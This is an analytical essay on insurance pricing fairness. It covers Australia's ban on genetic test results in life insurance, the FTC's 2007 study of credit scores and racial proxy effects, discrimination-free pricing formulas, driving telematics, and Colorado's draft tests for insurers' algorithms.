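The cost is less than A$4 per decision. The last step of the calculation overstates it, because carriers pay premiums and many would have bought some cover anyway. Other steps understate it, because the 8.4 covers people who are already ill but not healthy carriers, and the calculation is based on carriers applying no more often than anyone else, which is the point in dispute. If they applied five times as often, the cost would still be only about A$4.5 million.

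The larger omission is every disease other than Huntington's. Monash University's *Genetic discrimination ban paves the way for expansion of life-saving DNA screening* reports that about one young adult in 50 carries a high-risk variant for certain cancers or for inherited high cholesterol. At that rate, about 5,000 of the 250,000 applicants each year would be carriers. Doctors can often prevent these diseases or treat them early, so each carrier's extra claims would be far smaller than a Huntington's carrier's. Most carriers don't know their status now, but more will if the ban succeeds in encouraging tests.

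In 2014, the actuary Robert Howard modelled the effect for the Canadian Institute of Actuaries. He estimated that the cost of new life insurance would rise by roughly a third for men and half for women if many carriers of high-risk gene variants knew their results and bought large policies. The Treasury found no evidence of such damage in countries with bans. That is reassuring about the early years, but testing was still uncommon, and life insurance claims can take decades to arrive.

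To estimate the benefits, the Treasury assumed that fear of insurers prevents 1% to 10% of the tests that would otherwise take place, and that 1% of tests find a raised risk. On these assumptions, a ban would help 38 to 418 people a year and save A$1.3 million to A$13.8 million in health spending. The Treasury found a total ban better than a financial limit or a ban with exceptions, with average net benefits of A$6.6 million against A$4.4 million. This ranking follows mostly from its assumption that a total ban would eliminate the deterrent effect, while the weaker options would remove 10% to 70% of it.

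The Financial Advice Association complained to the Senate committee that people with bad results could now buy as much cover as they liked, at other customers' expense. A cap like Britain's lets people with bad results buy enough cover to protect a family, but keeps their largest policies out of the pool. The sums above don't include this advantage. If many more people take tests, a cap will be the obvious amendment for a five-year review to consider.

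### Risks that nobody chose

Many supporters of bans also argue that it is unfair to make people pay for a genetic risk, because people do not choose their genes. A woman with a BRCA1 variant did nothing to acquire it and can't get rid of it, whereas a smoker can stop smoking. This argument does not depend on evidence about testing.

Age is a hard case for this argument. Nobody chooses to be 60, yet life insurers charge a 60-year-old many times what they charge a 30-year-old, and few people object. The usual defence is that everyone who lives long enough passes through every age, so age-based prices treat people much alike over a whole life. A genetic variant is different because carriers have it for life and other people never do. This is a good reason to treat age and genes differently, but it depends on whether the same people always pay more, not on whether they can control the trait.

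Illness is even harder to reconcile with the argument. The Act lets an insurer refuse someone diagnosed with Huntington's disease, who has no more choice about having it than they did before the diagnosis. If lack of control were enough to rule out a higher price, life insurers would have to ignore most illnesses too, as health insurers do under community rating. Australia did not go that far, and BioNews (2026), a commentary by one of the leaders of DNA Screen, stresses that life insurance there is still priced by risk.

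Low-risk customers didn't choose their genes either, so they can't claim to deserve a low price for their good luck. This weakens their complaint about paying a little more, but it doesn't show that they should pay rather than taxpayers in general, who include the lucky people without life insurance. This was also the objection to the equal prices of the 1880s, though it is weaker here because the Treasury's estimate of the cost is so small.

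The deterrence argument explains the Act better because it concerns a choice. A carrier can't change her genes, but she can decide whether to be tested, and the result may let her lower her risk. Breast Cancer Network Australia told the Treasury that preventive surgery cuts the risk of breast cancer by at least 95% in women with a BRCA variant. Charging her more because of the result discourages testing, whereas charging her more for her age or a diagnosed illness discourages nothing so useful. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *New protections end genetic discrimination in life insurance* (2026) makes this argument when it objects to forcing people to choose between their health and their finances. The strength of the argument depends on how many people insurers deter from testing, which nobody has measured.

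### What family history gives away

Family history is the other test of the argument from lack of control, because it carries some of the same information as the banned results and people can't choose their parents or their genes. A child of someone with Huntington's has a 50% chance of inheriting the variant. Australian insurers may not ask whether the child has it, but they may ask about the parent's disease and charge for the 50% risk. They may also ask about diagnoses in cousins, although Tiller wanted to limit family history questions to parents, children and siblings.

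Insurers that may use family history but not genetic test results have to rely on the less precise of the two. With family history alone, an insurer charges two sisters the same even if only one has the variant, whereas a test would distinguish them. Under Lippert-Rasmussen's standard, decision-makers should use all the relevant information reasonably available, which would favour using the test.

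A practical reason to let insurers use family history is that they would otherwise lose their main protection against adverse selection. The Treasury's low estimate depends on their using it, since family history reveals at least 97% of the Huntington's cases in its calculation. People also learn about a parent's illness whether or not they want to, so pricing by family history does not deter them from taking a test the way pricing by test results does.

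But the rule on volunteered results weakens this compromise as testing spreads. Suppose 200 applicants each have a parent with Huntington's, and 100 of them carry the variant. At first the insurer charges all of them for a 50% risk. If 60 take the test, about 30 learn that they are clear, show the result and pay the ordinary price. The remaining 170 still include all 100 carriers, so their average risk is now 59%, and their claims will eventually push up the price for the whole group. If everyone took the test, only carriers would remain in the group, and the insurer would end up charging them for the full risk of their variant without having seen any adverse results.

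## Credit scores and driving data in car insurance

People who pay their bills late make more car insurance claims, and American insurers have charged them more since the 1990s. Nobody has established why they make more claims, whereas doctors largely understand how a BRCA variant leads to cancer. The practice raises the question of whether a reliable prediction can justify a higher price when nobody knows the cause.

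### From a credit report to a price

A credit-based insurance score is a number that predicts a person's insurance claims from their history of borrowing and repayment. Banks use much the same information to predict whether a customer will repay a loan. Fair Isaac, which already sold credit scores to lenders, introduced the first modern score for home insurance in 1993 and one for car insurance in 1995. Within about a decade, the fifteen largest car insurers, with 72% of the American market, all used such scores, according to the Federal Trade Commission's report to Congress, *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007).

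Analysts build a score like any other predictive model, using past customers' credit reports and the claims those customers later made. The score is based mainly on late payments, debts close to the credit limit, recent applications for credit, and the age and types of accounts.

Most insurers keep their models secret, so the FTC built its own. It started from 180 items on credit reports and kept the fifteen that predicted best. Each item gives a driver a factor, and the score is the product of the factors. A driver with no serious late payments or court judgments on file got a factor of 1.14, and one with any got 1.00. A driver with no account above 75% of its limit got 1.25, and one with six or more such accounts got 1.00. If two drivers differed only in these two respects, the first would score 1.14 × 1.25 = 1.43 times as high, and the model would predict claims about 30% lower. Some factors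 look odd on their own. For example, late payments on one kind of account improved the score, because they were a milder sign than late payments elsewhere, which another item had already counted.

### What the FTC found in 2007

In 2003 Congress ordered the FTC to find out whether credit-based insurance scores predict claims, whether they act as a proxy for race, and whether a different score could predict claims equally well with smaller gaps between racial groups.

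The FTC obtained policy records from five insurers that together had 27% of the American car insurance market in 2000. The records covered July 2000 to June 2001 and came through an actuarial firm that had already used them in a study for the insurance industry. Insurers don't record their customers' race, so FTC staff estimated it. They matched customers to Social Security records, which had no Hispanic or Asian category before 1981, and to a list of Hispanic surnames. For some people they used a probability based on the racial mix of their census block. They had no data on individual incomes, so they used the neighbourhood's median income.

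Credit scores predicted claims on all four main kinds of cover. For damage to other people's property, insurers paid out $119 a year per car for the tenth of drivers with the lowest scores and $63 for the tenth with the highest. After the FTC allowed for age, driving history and other standard factors, the lowest tenth still cost 1.7 times as much. The difference came almost entirely from the number of claims, not their size, except in cover against theft, fire and similar losses. The lowest tenth made only 12 collision claims a year per 100 cars, so the great majority of them made none that year.

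The FTC then examined how the scores would affect each racial group. Because the insurers had set most of the premiums in the data without scores, it compared predicted claims costs with and without them.

| Group | Rank of the group's median score among all drivers | Change in predicted cost when scores are used | Same change after removing the proxy effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23rd percentile | +10.0% | +8.9% |
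| Hispanic | 32nd percentile | +4.2% | +3.5% |
| Asian | 52nd percentile | −4.9% | −4.8% |
| Non-Hispanic white | 54th percentile | −1.6% | −1.4% |

To calculate the last column, the FTC added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to the model, so that the score's estimated effect no longer included cost differences between groups. It then used this corrected effect to predict costs again, without race. The difference between the two columns is the proxy effect, which was 1.1 percentage points for Black drivers (roughly a ninth of the increase) and 0.7 for Hispanic drivers (roughly a sixth). The FTC found proportionally similar proxy effects in other ordinary factors, such as where a customer lived and how long they had been with the company.

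Although the proxy effect was small, most of the 10% increase remained because scores also predicted claims among Black drivers alone and among white drivers alone, and Black drivers had lower scores. Commissioner Leibowitz voted for the report but called its results "no cause for celebration" in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz* (2007).

The results also differ by kind of cover. For property damage, Black drivers cost insurers about 1% more than otherwise similar white drivers, a difference within the range of chance. They still had lower scores, so score-based prices would charge them more for this cover. Among drivers with equal scores, the FTC found that Black drivers cost 7% less than white drivers, though this too was within the range of chance. If that estimate is right, score-based prices overcharge Black drivers as a group for property damage. For the other three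 kinds of cover, Black drivers cost 26% to 46% more than white drivers with the same scores, so score-based prices would undercharge them as a group. The highest figure, for theft and similar losses, is the least reliable because the FTC had no good measure of local theft.

### The search for a fairer score

The FTC tried to build a score that predicted as well as its own model with smaller racial gaps. It first controlled for race, ethnicity and income while choosing the credit items, and thirteen of the fifteen items stayed the same. It then built a score using only white customers' records, so that no item could be chosen because it distinguished between races. Eight of the fifteen items changed, but the new ones measured the same sorts of behaviour. Both scores predicted about as well as the original and left the racial gaps almost unchanged. Removing the proxy effect made little difference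 because it contributed little to the original score.

A third attempt penalized items that differed a lot between racial groups. The resulting score contained no direct measure of late payment. The share of Black drivers with scores in the lowest tenth fell from 27% to 14%, but the score was a much weaker predictor of claims. The FTC concluded that no readily available method would both reduce racial differences and predict claims well, but accepted that someone else might find one.

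### Commissioner Harbour's dissent

The FTC released the report by four votes to one. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, Harbour (2007) did not trust the data. The FTC can compel companies to answer questions under oath, and had ordered 99 oil companies to do so for a recent study of petrol prices, but here it relied on data that insurers chose to provide. The insurers removed the company names, so staff could not tell which company a record came from. The sample had too few poor and minority customers, which staff corrected by giving more weight to those it did include. High-risk drivers were probably under-represented too. Harbour accepted that scores might predict claims, but thought the proxy effect might be larger than measured.

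Majoras, Kovacic and Rosch (2007) replied for the majority in *Study of Insurance Scores Pursuant to Section 215*. They noted that the companies had vouched for the data in writing in March 2007, and that a false statement could be a crime. The companies also held no information on race, so they could not have known which records to alter to get a particular racial result. The majority also pointed to studies by the Texas insurance department, which Harbour had recommended as a model. Texas had used its legal powers to get data from six insurers, and it too had found that low scores were associated with higher claims and that Black and Hispanic customers had lower scores.

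This is a good answer on those two findings, but Harbour had the stronger point on the size of the proxy effect. If the records list some Black drivers as white, the model attributes part of the difference between the groups to the score instead of to race. Errors in the race data therefore tend to make the measured proxy effect too small. The study is good evidence that scores are not mainly a proxy for race, but weaker evidence that the proxy effect is as low as 1.1%.

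In a joint statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), civil rights and consumer groups called the FTC's study biased and asked Congress to ban the scores. The president of the National Fair Housing Alliance said that social and economic factors affected the scores more than loan payment history did. Late payments had the largest effect in the FTC's model, though insurers' secret models may differ. Rice, also of the Alliance, told Congress that a 2004 study by the state of Missouri found that race was the best single predictor of a person's score. That study compared postcodes rather than people, so it is weaker evidence about individuals.

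### How a deleted label can still affect the price

An insurer that never records race can still charge for it indirectly through credit scores. Suppose drivers belong to group A or group B, and expected claims are £200 a year in group A and £400 in group B, whatever the driver's credit score. Half of all drivers have a low score, and group B makes up 70% of low scorers and 20% of high scorers. Expected claims then average £340 for low scorers and £240 for high scorers, so an insurer that prices on credit score would charge low scorers more, even though the score predicts claims only because it is correlated with group.

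| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, group A | £200 | £200 |
| Expected cost, group B | £400 | £400 |
| Share of drivers in group B | 70% | 20% |
| Price if the insurer deletes the group label | £340 | £240 |
| Discrimination-free price | £290 | £290 |

The law forbids the insurer to use group membership, so it averages claims by score alone. Low scorers' claims average 0.7 × £400 + 0.3 × £200 = £340, and high scorers' claims average £240. The score looks like a useful predictor, although claims don't vary with it within either group. Low scorers in group A also lose out, because they pay £340 when their group's claims average £200.

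Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*, showed how to remove this effect. Write μ(x, d) for the expected cost of people with permitted characteristics x who belong to protected group d. The price after deleting the label is

μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

where the sum runs over the groups and P(d | x) is group d's share among people with characteristics x. The proxy enters through this share, because it differs between low and high scorers. The discrimination-free price replaces it with the group's share of all customers:

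h(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d)

Group B makes up 45% of all drivers in the example, so both scores get 0.45 × £400 + 0.55 × £200 = £290.

The formula still charges low scorers more when a low score predicts higher claims within each group. Suppose a low score also adds £100 to expected claims in both groups, so that low scorers cost £300 in group A and £500 in group B. Deleting the group label gives prices of £440 for low scorers and £240 for high scorers, a gap of £200. The formula gives £390 and £290, a gap of £100, which is what a low score adds within each group.

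The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor had published the idea a decade earlier, in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). They proposed it as a compromise between banning contested variables, such as postcodes and credit scores, and using them freely. Lindholm and colleagues describe Pope and Sydnor's procedure as essentially the same as their own. They added a probabilistic justification and addressed the shortfall the procedure can cause in an insurer's income.

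That shortfall appears in their example of 589 health insurance customers who made 112 claims. Women claimed more than men whether or not they smoked, and 85% of smokers were women. Estimates that ignored sex were 0.229 claims a year for each smoker and 0.176 for each non-smoker. The discrimination-free estimates were 0.200 and 0.184, but prices based on them would have paid for only 110.77 claims. An insurer can make up the shortfall by adjusting the weights, here by counting women as 48.3% of customers instead of their actual 44.8%.

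The method also makes prices less accurate. In the car insurance example, an insurer that used the group label would match each group's expected cost exactly. Without the label, its prices would differ from the expected cost of the driver's group by £74 on average, and the discrimination-free price would differ by £99. An insurer that was the only one to charge the discrimination-free price would also face adverse selection. A rival could offer high scorers £240, leaving the first insurer with low scorers who cost £340 each and pay £290. The rule is therefore safer for an insurer if every company has to follow it.

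The formula requires data on the protected characteristic, which is a practical obstacle. To average over race, an insurer must know what customers of each race cost, and American insurers don't have those records. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) covers the case where the insurer has only a privacy-protected version of them. The formula also fails where the groups don't overlap. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a degree from a girls' college, since there is no data on what a man with that degree would cost. Altenburger and Ho, in *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, also found limits in Pope and Sydnor's method when they studied the use of consumer data to target food-safety inspections.

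Proxy effects occur in real prices. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) describes a report for which researchers including Lindholm and Richman analysed a motor insurance portfolio. They found that standard models would charge young members of one ethnic minority more than if ethnicity had no influence on prices.

Scholars still disagree about what the right price is. Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, call a price free of discrimination if small changes in the protected characteristic do not change it. To avoid cross-subsidies, they also require the expected loss for each set of permitted characteristics to stay the same. In the car insurance example, this would keep the expected loss of low scorers at £340, the figure Lindholm and colleagues set out to remove. Removing proxy effects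 also need not produce equal outcomes. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm and colleagues built an example with no proxy discrimination whose natural price failed the three most popular tests of fairness between groups.

### Prediction without a known cause

The FTC collected several explanations for the link between credit and claims. A careful person may both pay bills on time and drive cautiously. Money trouble may distract drivers, or lead them to claim for small dents that others would pay to fix themselves. People with low scores may also put more miles on each car, perhaps because more people share it, and may spend less on repairs.

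The FTC could test only the last of these explanations, poor maintenance. If it were the main reason, scores should predict little for new cars, which have had no time to deteriorate. Among cars from 1997 or later, the drivers with the lowest scores cost 1.68 times as much as those with the highest, compared with 1.81 times among cars from 1992 or earlier. Maintenance may therefore explain a small part of the link. The FTC concluded that it did not know what explained the rest.

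The argument for requiring a cause is that these explanations would justify different prices. If mileage explains the link, an insurer should charge for mileage, and a low scorer who rarely drives is paying for other people's driving. If low scorers claim for smaller dents, they cost the insurer more without being more dangerous on the road. The case for using the score is strongest if it reflects carefulness, since drivers can then be said to pay for their own conduct. But a low score may also result from an illness, a lost job or an error in the credit report, none of which obviously affects how someone drives.

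Knowing why a correlation holds also helps insurers see when it is likely to fail. In 2020 Congress let borrowers postpone payments during the pandemic and told lenders to keep reporting their accounts as up to date. Credit reports then captured less of borrowers' financial distress than before. An insurer that doesn't know why credit scores predict claims can't tell in advance whether such a change will make the scores less accurate.

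Insurers reply that they have never had to show that a rating factor causes losses, and American courts and actuarial standards mostly support them. The FTC also had reason to think that scores help some customers, because insurers may be willing to cover high-risk drivers if they can estimate the risk. But the FTC had little hard data on the size of these benefits.

Prediction alone can't justify using a factor, because that test would also let car insurers charge by race. In the FTC's figures, Black drivers cost insurers 48% more than otherwise similar white drivers for injuries to other people and 43% more for collisions. But banning every factor without a known cause would exclude too much, since insurers seldom prove why any of their factors predict claims. The case against credit scores is stronger when critics add that using them hurts Black drivers most, that poverty and past discrimination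 probably contribute to this disparity, and that insurers have made little effort to find a more direct measure.

### Limits and bans

By June 2006, 48 states had regulated insurers' use of credit information, but few had banned it. Twenty-seven of them had copied or closely followed a model law that the National Conference of Insurance Legislators released in 2002. The model law forbids insurers to refuse a customer or raise a price solely because of credit, and requires them to tell customers when credit counted against them. The first rule is weak because an insurer can comply by considering any other factor as well. Hawaii banned credit information in car insurance by statute. California and Massachusetts kept it out through their control of insurers' rates, and New Jersey had recently given up a similar ban.

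Washington State's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, tried to ban the use of credit scores without the legislature. A bill he supported in 2021 passed a Senate committee and then stalled, according to the news site State of Reform. On 23 March he issued an emergency rule that temporarily banned the scores, arguing that pandemic measures had made credit reports unreliable. In April a judge refused to suspend the rule, finding that the insurers were unlikely to win, the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner (2021) reported. The same judge struck it down on narrow grounds in October.

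Kreidler tried again in February 2022 with an ordinary rule for car, home and renters' insurance, which would have lasted at least three years, according to Bissett's *Washington State Judge Overturns Credit Scoring Ban*, a report in an insurance agents' magazine. The rule never took effect, because another judge, Indu Thomas, overturned it in July. She found credible information in the record that credit scores are discriminatory, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Washington Commissioner Exceeded Authority on Credit Score Ban* (2022). But she held that the commissioner could not use the general ban on "unfairly discriminatory" rates to override specific laws in which the legislature had allowed insurers to use credit history. Kreidler did not appeal. As in this case, exceptions to the cost rule in American insurance law usually have to come from legislatures.

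The emergency rule changed prices while it lasted. Insurance Journal's *Commissioner’s Credit Scoring Ban* (2021) reported that, according to insurers' associations, the rule raised premiums for more than a million residents and hit older people hardest. In a statement published as Washington Senate Democrats' *Mullet court ruling reaffirms use of credit scores in insurance rates* (2022), Senator Mark Mullet, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's insurance committee, argued that people with strong credit had earned their low rates and deserved to keep them.

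The insurers' number comes from one side of the lawsuit and counts only the customers whose premiums rose. A ban on a rating factor mostly moves costs between customers. The FTC had estimated that using scores lowers predicted costs for 59% of drivers, by a median of 13%, and raises them for 41%, by a median of 16%. Undoing this would raise the price by about 15% for a typical driver in the first group and cut it by about 14% for one in the second. A million people could therefore be expected to pay more even if insurers collected the same total as before. The complaint about older people is also plausible, since the FTC found that older drivers tend to have higher scores. Nobody seems to have independently measured who gained and who lost in Washington.

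The evidence on access to insurance is slightly better. Every state runs a programme of last resort for drivers whom no private insurer will accept. The share of cars in these programmes fell in the late 1990s and then levelled off, and the trend was almost identical in states that let insurers use credit scores and states that did not. So neither allowing nor banning credit scores visibly changed insurers' willingness to accept risky drivers.

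### Watching how people drive

Insurers now offer drivers another way to prove that they are a good risk. A phone app, a plug-in device or the car itself records speed, mileage, hard braking and time of day, and the insurer uses the record to set a discount or price. A customer with poor credit can show that she drives gently. This seems to answer the old complaint that insurers judge people by what others have done.

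The best study of such a scheme is *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), by the economists Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman. They analysed the records of a large American car insurer that let customers accept a short period of monitoring in return for a possible discount on later premiums, and matched those records with competitors' prices. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who signed up became about 30% safer while the insurer was monitoring them. This is a strong argument for monitoring, apart from accurate pricing, because using age, sex and credit history does nothing comparable to prevent crashes.

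The same result complicates the claim that monitoring reveals how risky a driver really is. Suppose a driver normally costs the insurer $500 a year but 30% less, or $350, while monitored. An insurer that bases its price on the monitored period and charges $350 from then on loses $150 a year if the driver returns to old habits. To set the right price, it has to look at how other monitored drivers behaved after the monitoring ended.

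The insurer also needs other drivers' records to interpret the monitoring data. In the FTC's figures, drivers made 7.6 collision claims a year for every 100 cars. Over six months, about 96 of 100 monitored cars would have no collision claim, so the insurer would learn almost nothing from crashes alone. It has to rely on hard braking or late-night trips, which matter only because other people who brake hard or drive late have crashed more often. Monitoring sorts drivers into much smaller classes, using evidence closer to the cause of accidents, but the insurer still infers each driver's price from group statistics.

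Smaller classes can introduce their own proxies. A nurse who works night shifts may drive as carefully as an office worker and still look riskier, and people who live on crowded city streets have to brake more often. If these drivers belong disproportionately to one ethnic group, the arithmetic of the two prices applies to braking data as it does to credit. But drivers have more control over their braking than over a credit score damaged by illness, because they can leave more distance to the car in front. On Eidelson's view, treating people as individuals involves giving weight to their own choices, so monitored driving is much better evidence than the records of people with similar finances.

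Voluntary monitoring can also put pressure on drivers who refuse it. As safe drivers leave the ordinary pool for a discount, the remaining customers cost more to insure on average, as do applicants who keep their genetic results private. This effect was limited in Jin and Vasserman's study because many customers were reluctant to be monitored and the insurer had to offer large discounts to persuade them. When they simulated a rule requiring the insurer to share its monitoring data with competitors, the insurer had less reason to pay for the data, so fewer people were monitored and consumers were worse off overall.

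Those customers had agreed to the monitoring. In January 2025 the FTC accused General Motors and its subsidiary OnStar of collecting drivers' data and selling it to consumer reporting agencies without adequate consent. The data allegedly included drivers' precise location, collected as often as every three seconds, and records of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. Insurers used the agencies' reports to set prices and refuse cover. The FTC finalized a settlement in January 2026 that bars the company from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years and requires it to get drivers' express consent before collecting it.

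Also in January 2025, Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity, alleging that they had paid phone app makers to include hidden tracking software and had gathered driving data on more than 45 million Americans. According to the complaint, the software could not reliably tell a driver from a passenger, so the driving data attributed to a bus passenger could include the bus driver's hard braking.

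Secret collection gives up the main advantage of monitoring, since drivers who do not know they are being recorded have no reason to drive more carefully. It also gathers more data than the insurer needs. A device could add up miles and hard stops and send only the totals, whereas a location reading every few seconds also reveals where the driver sleeps, worships and sees a doctor.

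## Colorado's tests for insurers' algorithms

The FTC studied credit scores once, for a report to Congress, but in 2021 Colorado became the first American state to require insurers to check their own models for unfair effects. The legislature left the choice of method to the state's insurance commissioner. Insurers now have to set up oversight committees, list their models and sign yearly reports, but as of June 2026 the commissioner had not adopted a test.

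### What the 2021 law forbids

The bill, SB 21-169, passed the House 41 to 23 and the Senate 19 to 13, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2021, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021). Consumer Reports' *Memorandum of Support for SB 21-169* (2021) argued that insurers were varying prices based on "highly questionable socioeconomic data" such as credit history, education and occupation.

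The law applies to external consumer data, which is information that an insurer uses to supplement its traditional ways of judging risk or to assess a customer's lifestyle. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021) lists credit scores, social media habits, location, purchases, home ownership, education, occupation, licences, civil judgments and court records. The law also covers any algorithm that uses such data, at every stage from marketing to claims. A life insurer may keep using medical information and family history without testing them, unless it feeds them into a model that also uses external data.

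An insurer breaks the law if its data or model correlates with race, sex, religion, disability or another listed trait, if using it produces a disproportionately negative outcome for the group with that trait, and if that outcome exceeds "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs. The first two conditions describe a disparate impact, and the third restores the old cost rule as a defence.

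The statute does not explain how to measure a "reasonable correlation", and the choice of measure decides most cases. In the FTC's car insurance study, credit scores raised predicted costs for Black drivers by 10%, and 1.1 percentage points of that increase came from a proxy effect. An insurer could argue that none of the increase is excessive, because people with low scores claimed more, whatever their race. A critic could answer that at least the 1.1 points are excessive, because they reflect race rather than the score.

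### Governance before testing

The commissioner first regulated how life insurers manage their models, in a rule that took effect in November 2023. It requires board oversight, a working group that includes lawyers, actuaries and data scientists, and an up-to-date inventory of every external data source and model. Insurers remain responsible for models they buy from other companies. While the rule was a draft, Brian Bayerle of the American Council of Life Insurers, the industry's trade association, called it "extremely prescriptive" and unworkable, according to Morelli's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*.

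The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended these duties to private car insurance and health plans from 15 October 2025. For car insurers, external data now includes the driving data they collect through apps and devices. In health insurance, a doctor or other provider must take final responsibility when a model informs a decision to refuse treatment. The 2021 law also covers home insurance, but the regulation doesn't yet.

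The regulation requires insurers to look for unfair discrimination only by race, although the law lists several other traits. *Protecting consumers* (2024), an article by the actuarial consulting firm Milliman, gives a practical reason. Insurers don't record their customers' race, but statisticians have a standard way to estimate it from names and addresses.

### The draft test, step by step

In September 2023 the Division published *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, which proposed a yearly test for life insurers that use external data to decide whom to accept and what to charge.

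**Estimating race.** The insurer would estimate each applicant's race with a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding. It multiplies three quantities from census data and name lists:

P(race | names, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(place | race)

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white. Her first name is three times as common among Black people as among white people. Her neighbourhood is home to 2 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 4 in every 10,000 white Americans. The odds that she is Black are then 1 × 3 × ½ = 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. Actual estimates use four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and white.

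**Comparing approvals.** The insurer would fit a statistical model of its decisions to accept or refuse applicants. The model could account for the type and size of the policy and the applicant's age, sex and tobacco use. If the difference between a group's approval rate and the rate for white applicants was statistically significant (a p-value below 0.05) and at least five percentage points, the insurer would go on to the last step.

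The insurer would make the same kind of comparison for the premium per $1,000 of cover. Here the threshold was a premium at least 5% above the average for all policies.

**Finding the responsible variable.** An insurer that crossed either threshold would model its decisions or premiums twice, first with every variable it had and then with estimated race added. If the effect of any external variable differed between the two versions, that variable, and any model that used it, would count as unfairly discriminatory under the draft. The insurer would then have to take reasonable steps immediately to correct the outcome and show that they had worked. It could choose the remedy, presumably including dropping the variable or giving it less weight.

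The thresholds allow some large differences. An insurer that approved 98% of white applicants and 94% of Black applicants would pass, although it refused Black applicants three times as often. Small insurers could also pass because they have too little data. If a company approved 90% of 2,000 white applicants and 84% of 100 Black applicants, a gap at least that large would arise by chance slightly more than one time in twenty. That is just above the draft's cut-off, so testing would stop. With 1,000 Black applicants, the same gap would clearly be statistically significant.

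### Three meanings of a fair price

Any test of this kind needs a definition of a fair price, and researchers have proposed several that can't all be met at once. Suppose a life insurer has 500 customers in group A and 500 in group B, all with the same policy. A poor credit record adds $100 to a customer's expected yearly claims in both groups, and membership of group B adds another $100 for reasons the insurer can't observe. In group A, 80% of customers have a good credit record, compared with 20% in group B.

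| Pricing rule | Price, good record | Price, poor record | Average, group A | Average, group B | Average distance from expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | A $200, B $300 | A $300, B $400 | $220 | $380 | $0 |
| Ignore the group | $220 | $380 | $252 | $348 | $32 |
| Remove the proxy effect | $250 | $350 | $270 | $330 | $50 |
| Equal averages, one price list | $300 | $300 | $300 | $300 | $80 |
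| Equal averages, two price lists | A $280, B $220 | A $380, B $320 | $300 | $300 | $80 |

The simplest test requires people with the same permitted characteristics to pay the same price. An insurer that ignores the group passes, as in the second row. A poor record then raises the price by $160 but claims by only $100, because a customer with a poor record probably belongs to group B.

Prices that use proxies in this way fail the second test. The prices in the third row pass it. They use the discrimination-free price of Lindholm and colleagues, and a poor record raises them by $100, exactly the amount it adds to claims. Group B still pays $60 more on average, because more of its members have poor records.

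The third test requires equal average prices across groups. With a single price list, each $1 gap between the prices for good and poor records creates a 60-cent gap between the group averages, so only a flat price of $300 passes. That price ignores a real predictor of claims. To keep the $100 difference and still equalize the averages, an insurer has to charge groups A and B different prices for the same record, as in the last row. That fails the first test, and if the groups are races it is direct discrimination.

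Recent papers disagree along the same lines. A 2026 proof by Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich implies that an insurer must lose accuracy if it moves its prices far enough towards the flat price. Miao and Pesenti's rule, also from 2026, would keep the prices of $220 and $380 that the proxy test rejects. If the insurer moves to $250 and $350, customers with good records pay $30 more than the average cost of people with their record. If it keeps $220 and $380, members of group A with poor records pay $80 more than they cost.

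### What the draft would have caught

The Division's draft began with a loose version of the third test. If the insurer ignores the group, group B's average premium is 16% above the overall average of $300. Removing the proxy effect lowers the gap to 10%, which is still above the 5% threshold. To stay below the threshold, the insurer would have to charge less than $50 extra for a poor record, even though a poor record adds $100 to claims.

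Crossing the line only triggers the search for a responsible variable. This search was flawed in the draft because it required insurers to model their premiums rather than their customers' claims. In the second row of the table, the record alone determines the premium. A model of premiums gives a poor record an effect of $160, and adding the group leaves it at $160 because the group doesn't otherwise affect the price. The insurer passes, although $60 of the difference is a proxy effect.

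Real prices rarely follow a straight line, so the model would fit them imperfectly, and estimated race might pick up part of the error. The effects of other variables would then shift for reasons unrelated to proxies. Because the draft treated any difference as a violation, an insurer could fail even if its prices contained no proxy effect.

Modelling claims would solve the first problem. In the example, the effect of a poor record on claims falls from $160 to $100 once the model includes the group, which isolates the $60. The FTC compared claims in this way in 2007, and the method would also fit the law's third condition, which refers to losses. But life insurers would find it harder than car insurers, because few policyholders die in any year, and an insurer that recently began using a new data source may wait decades for enough claims.

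### The objections, and why no test followed

Insurers and actuaries had several complaints, including about the estimates of race. Milliman calls the method fairly accurate but notes that many people's race can't be reliably inferred from their names and addresses. Commenters also said the draft was unclear about whether an insurer should use the probabilities or assign each person to the most likely group, so the woman in the example above could count as 60% Black or simply as Black.

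Random errors like these tend to hide discrimination. Suppose an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants. If a fifth of the people the method labels Black are white, and a twentieth of those it labels white are Black, the measured rates are 89.7% and 85.2%. The gap shrinks from 6 points to 4.5, and the insurer passes. But the errors are not entirely random, so they can also work against an insurer. The method is more likely to label people Black if they live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, which are often poorer, so some of the measured gap may come from poverty. A 2025 paper on discrimination-free pricing with privacy-protected data deals with imperfect labels, but the designers of a privacy scheme choose the rule for adding errors, whereas nobody fully knows the pattern of errors in guesses from names.

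The Division judged the method of estimating race good enough for testing, according to Milliman. The 2021 law does not require insurers to collect customers' race, so the alternative was probably no test at all. Insurers would use the estimates only to compare group averages, never to set an individual's price. An insurer unhappy with the errors could ask customers to volunteer their race for testing, though customers may not trust it with the answer.

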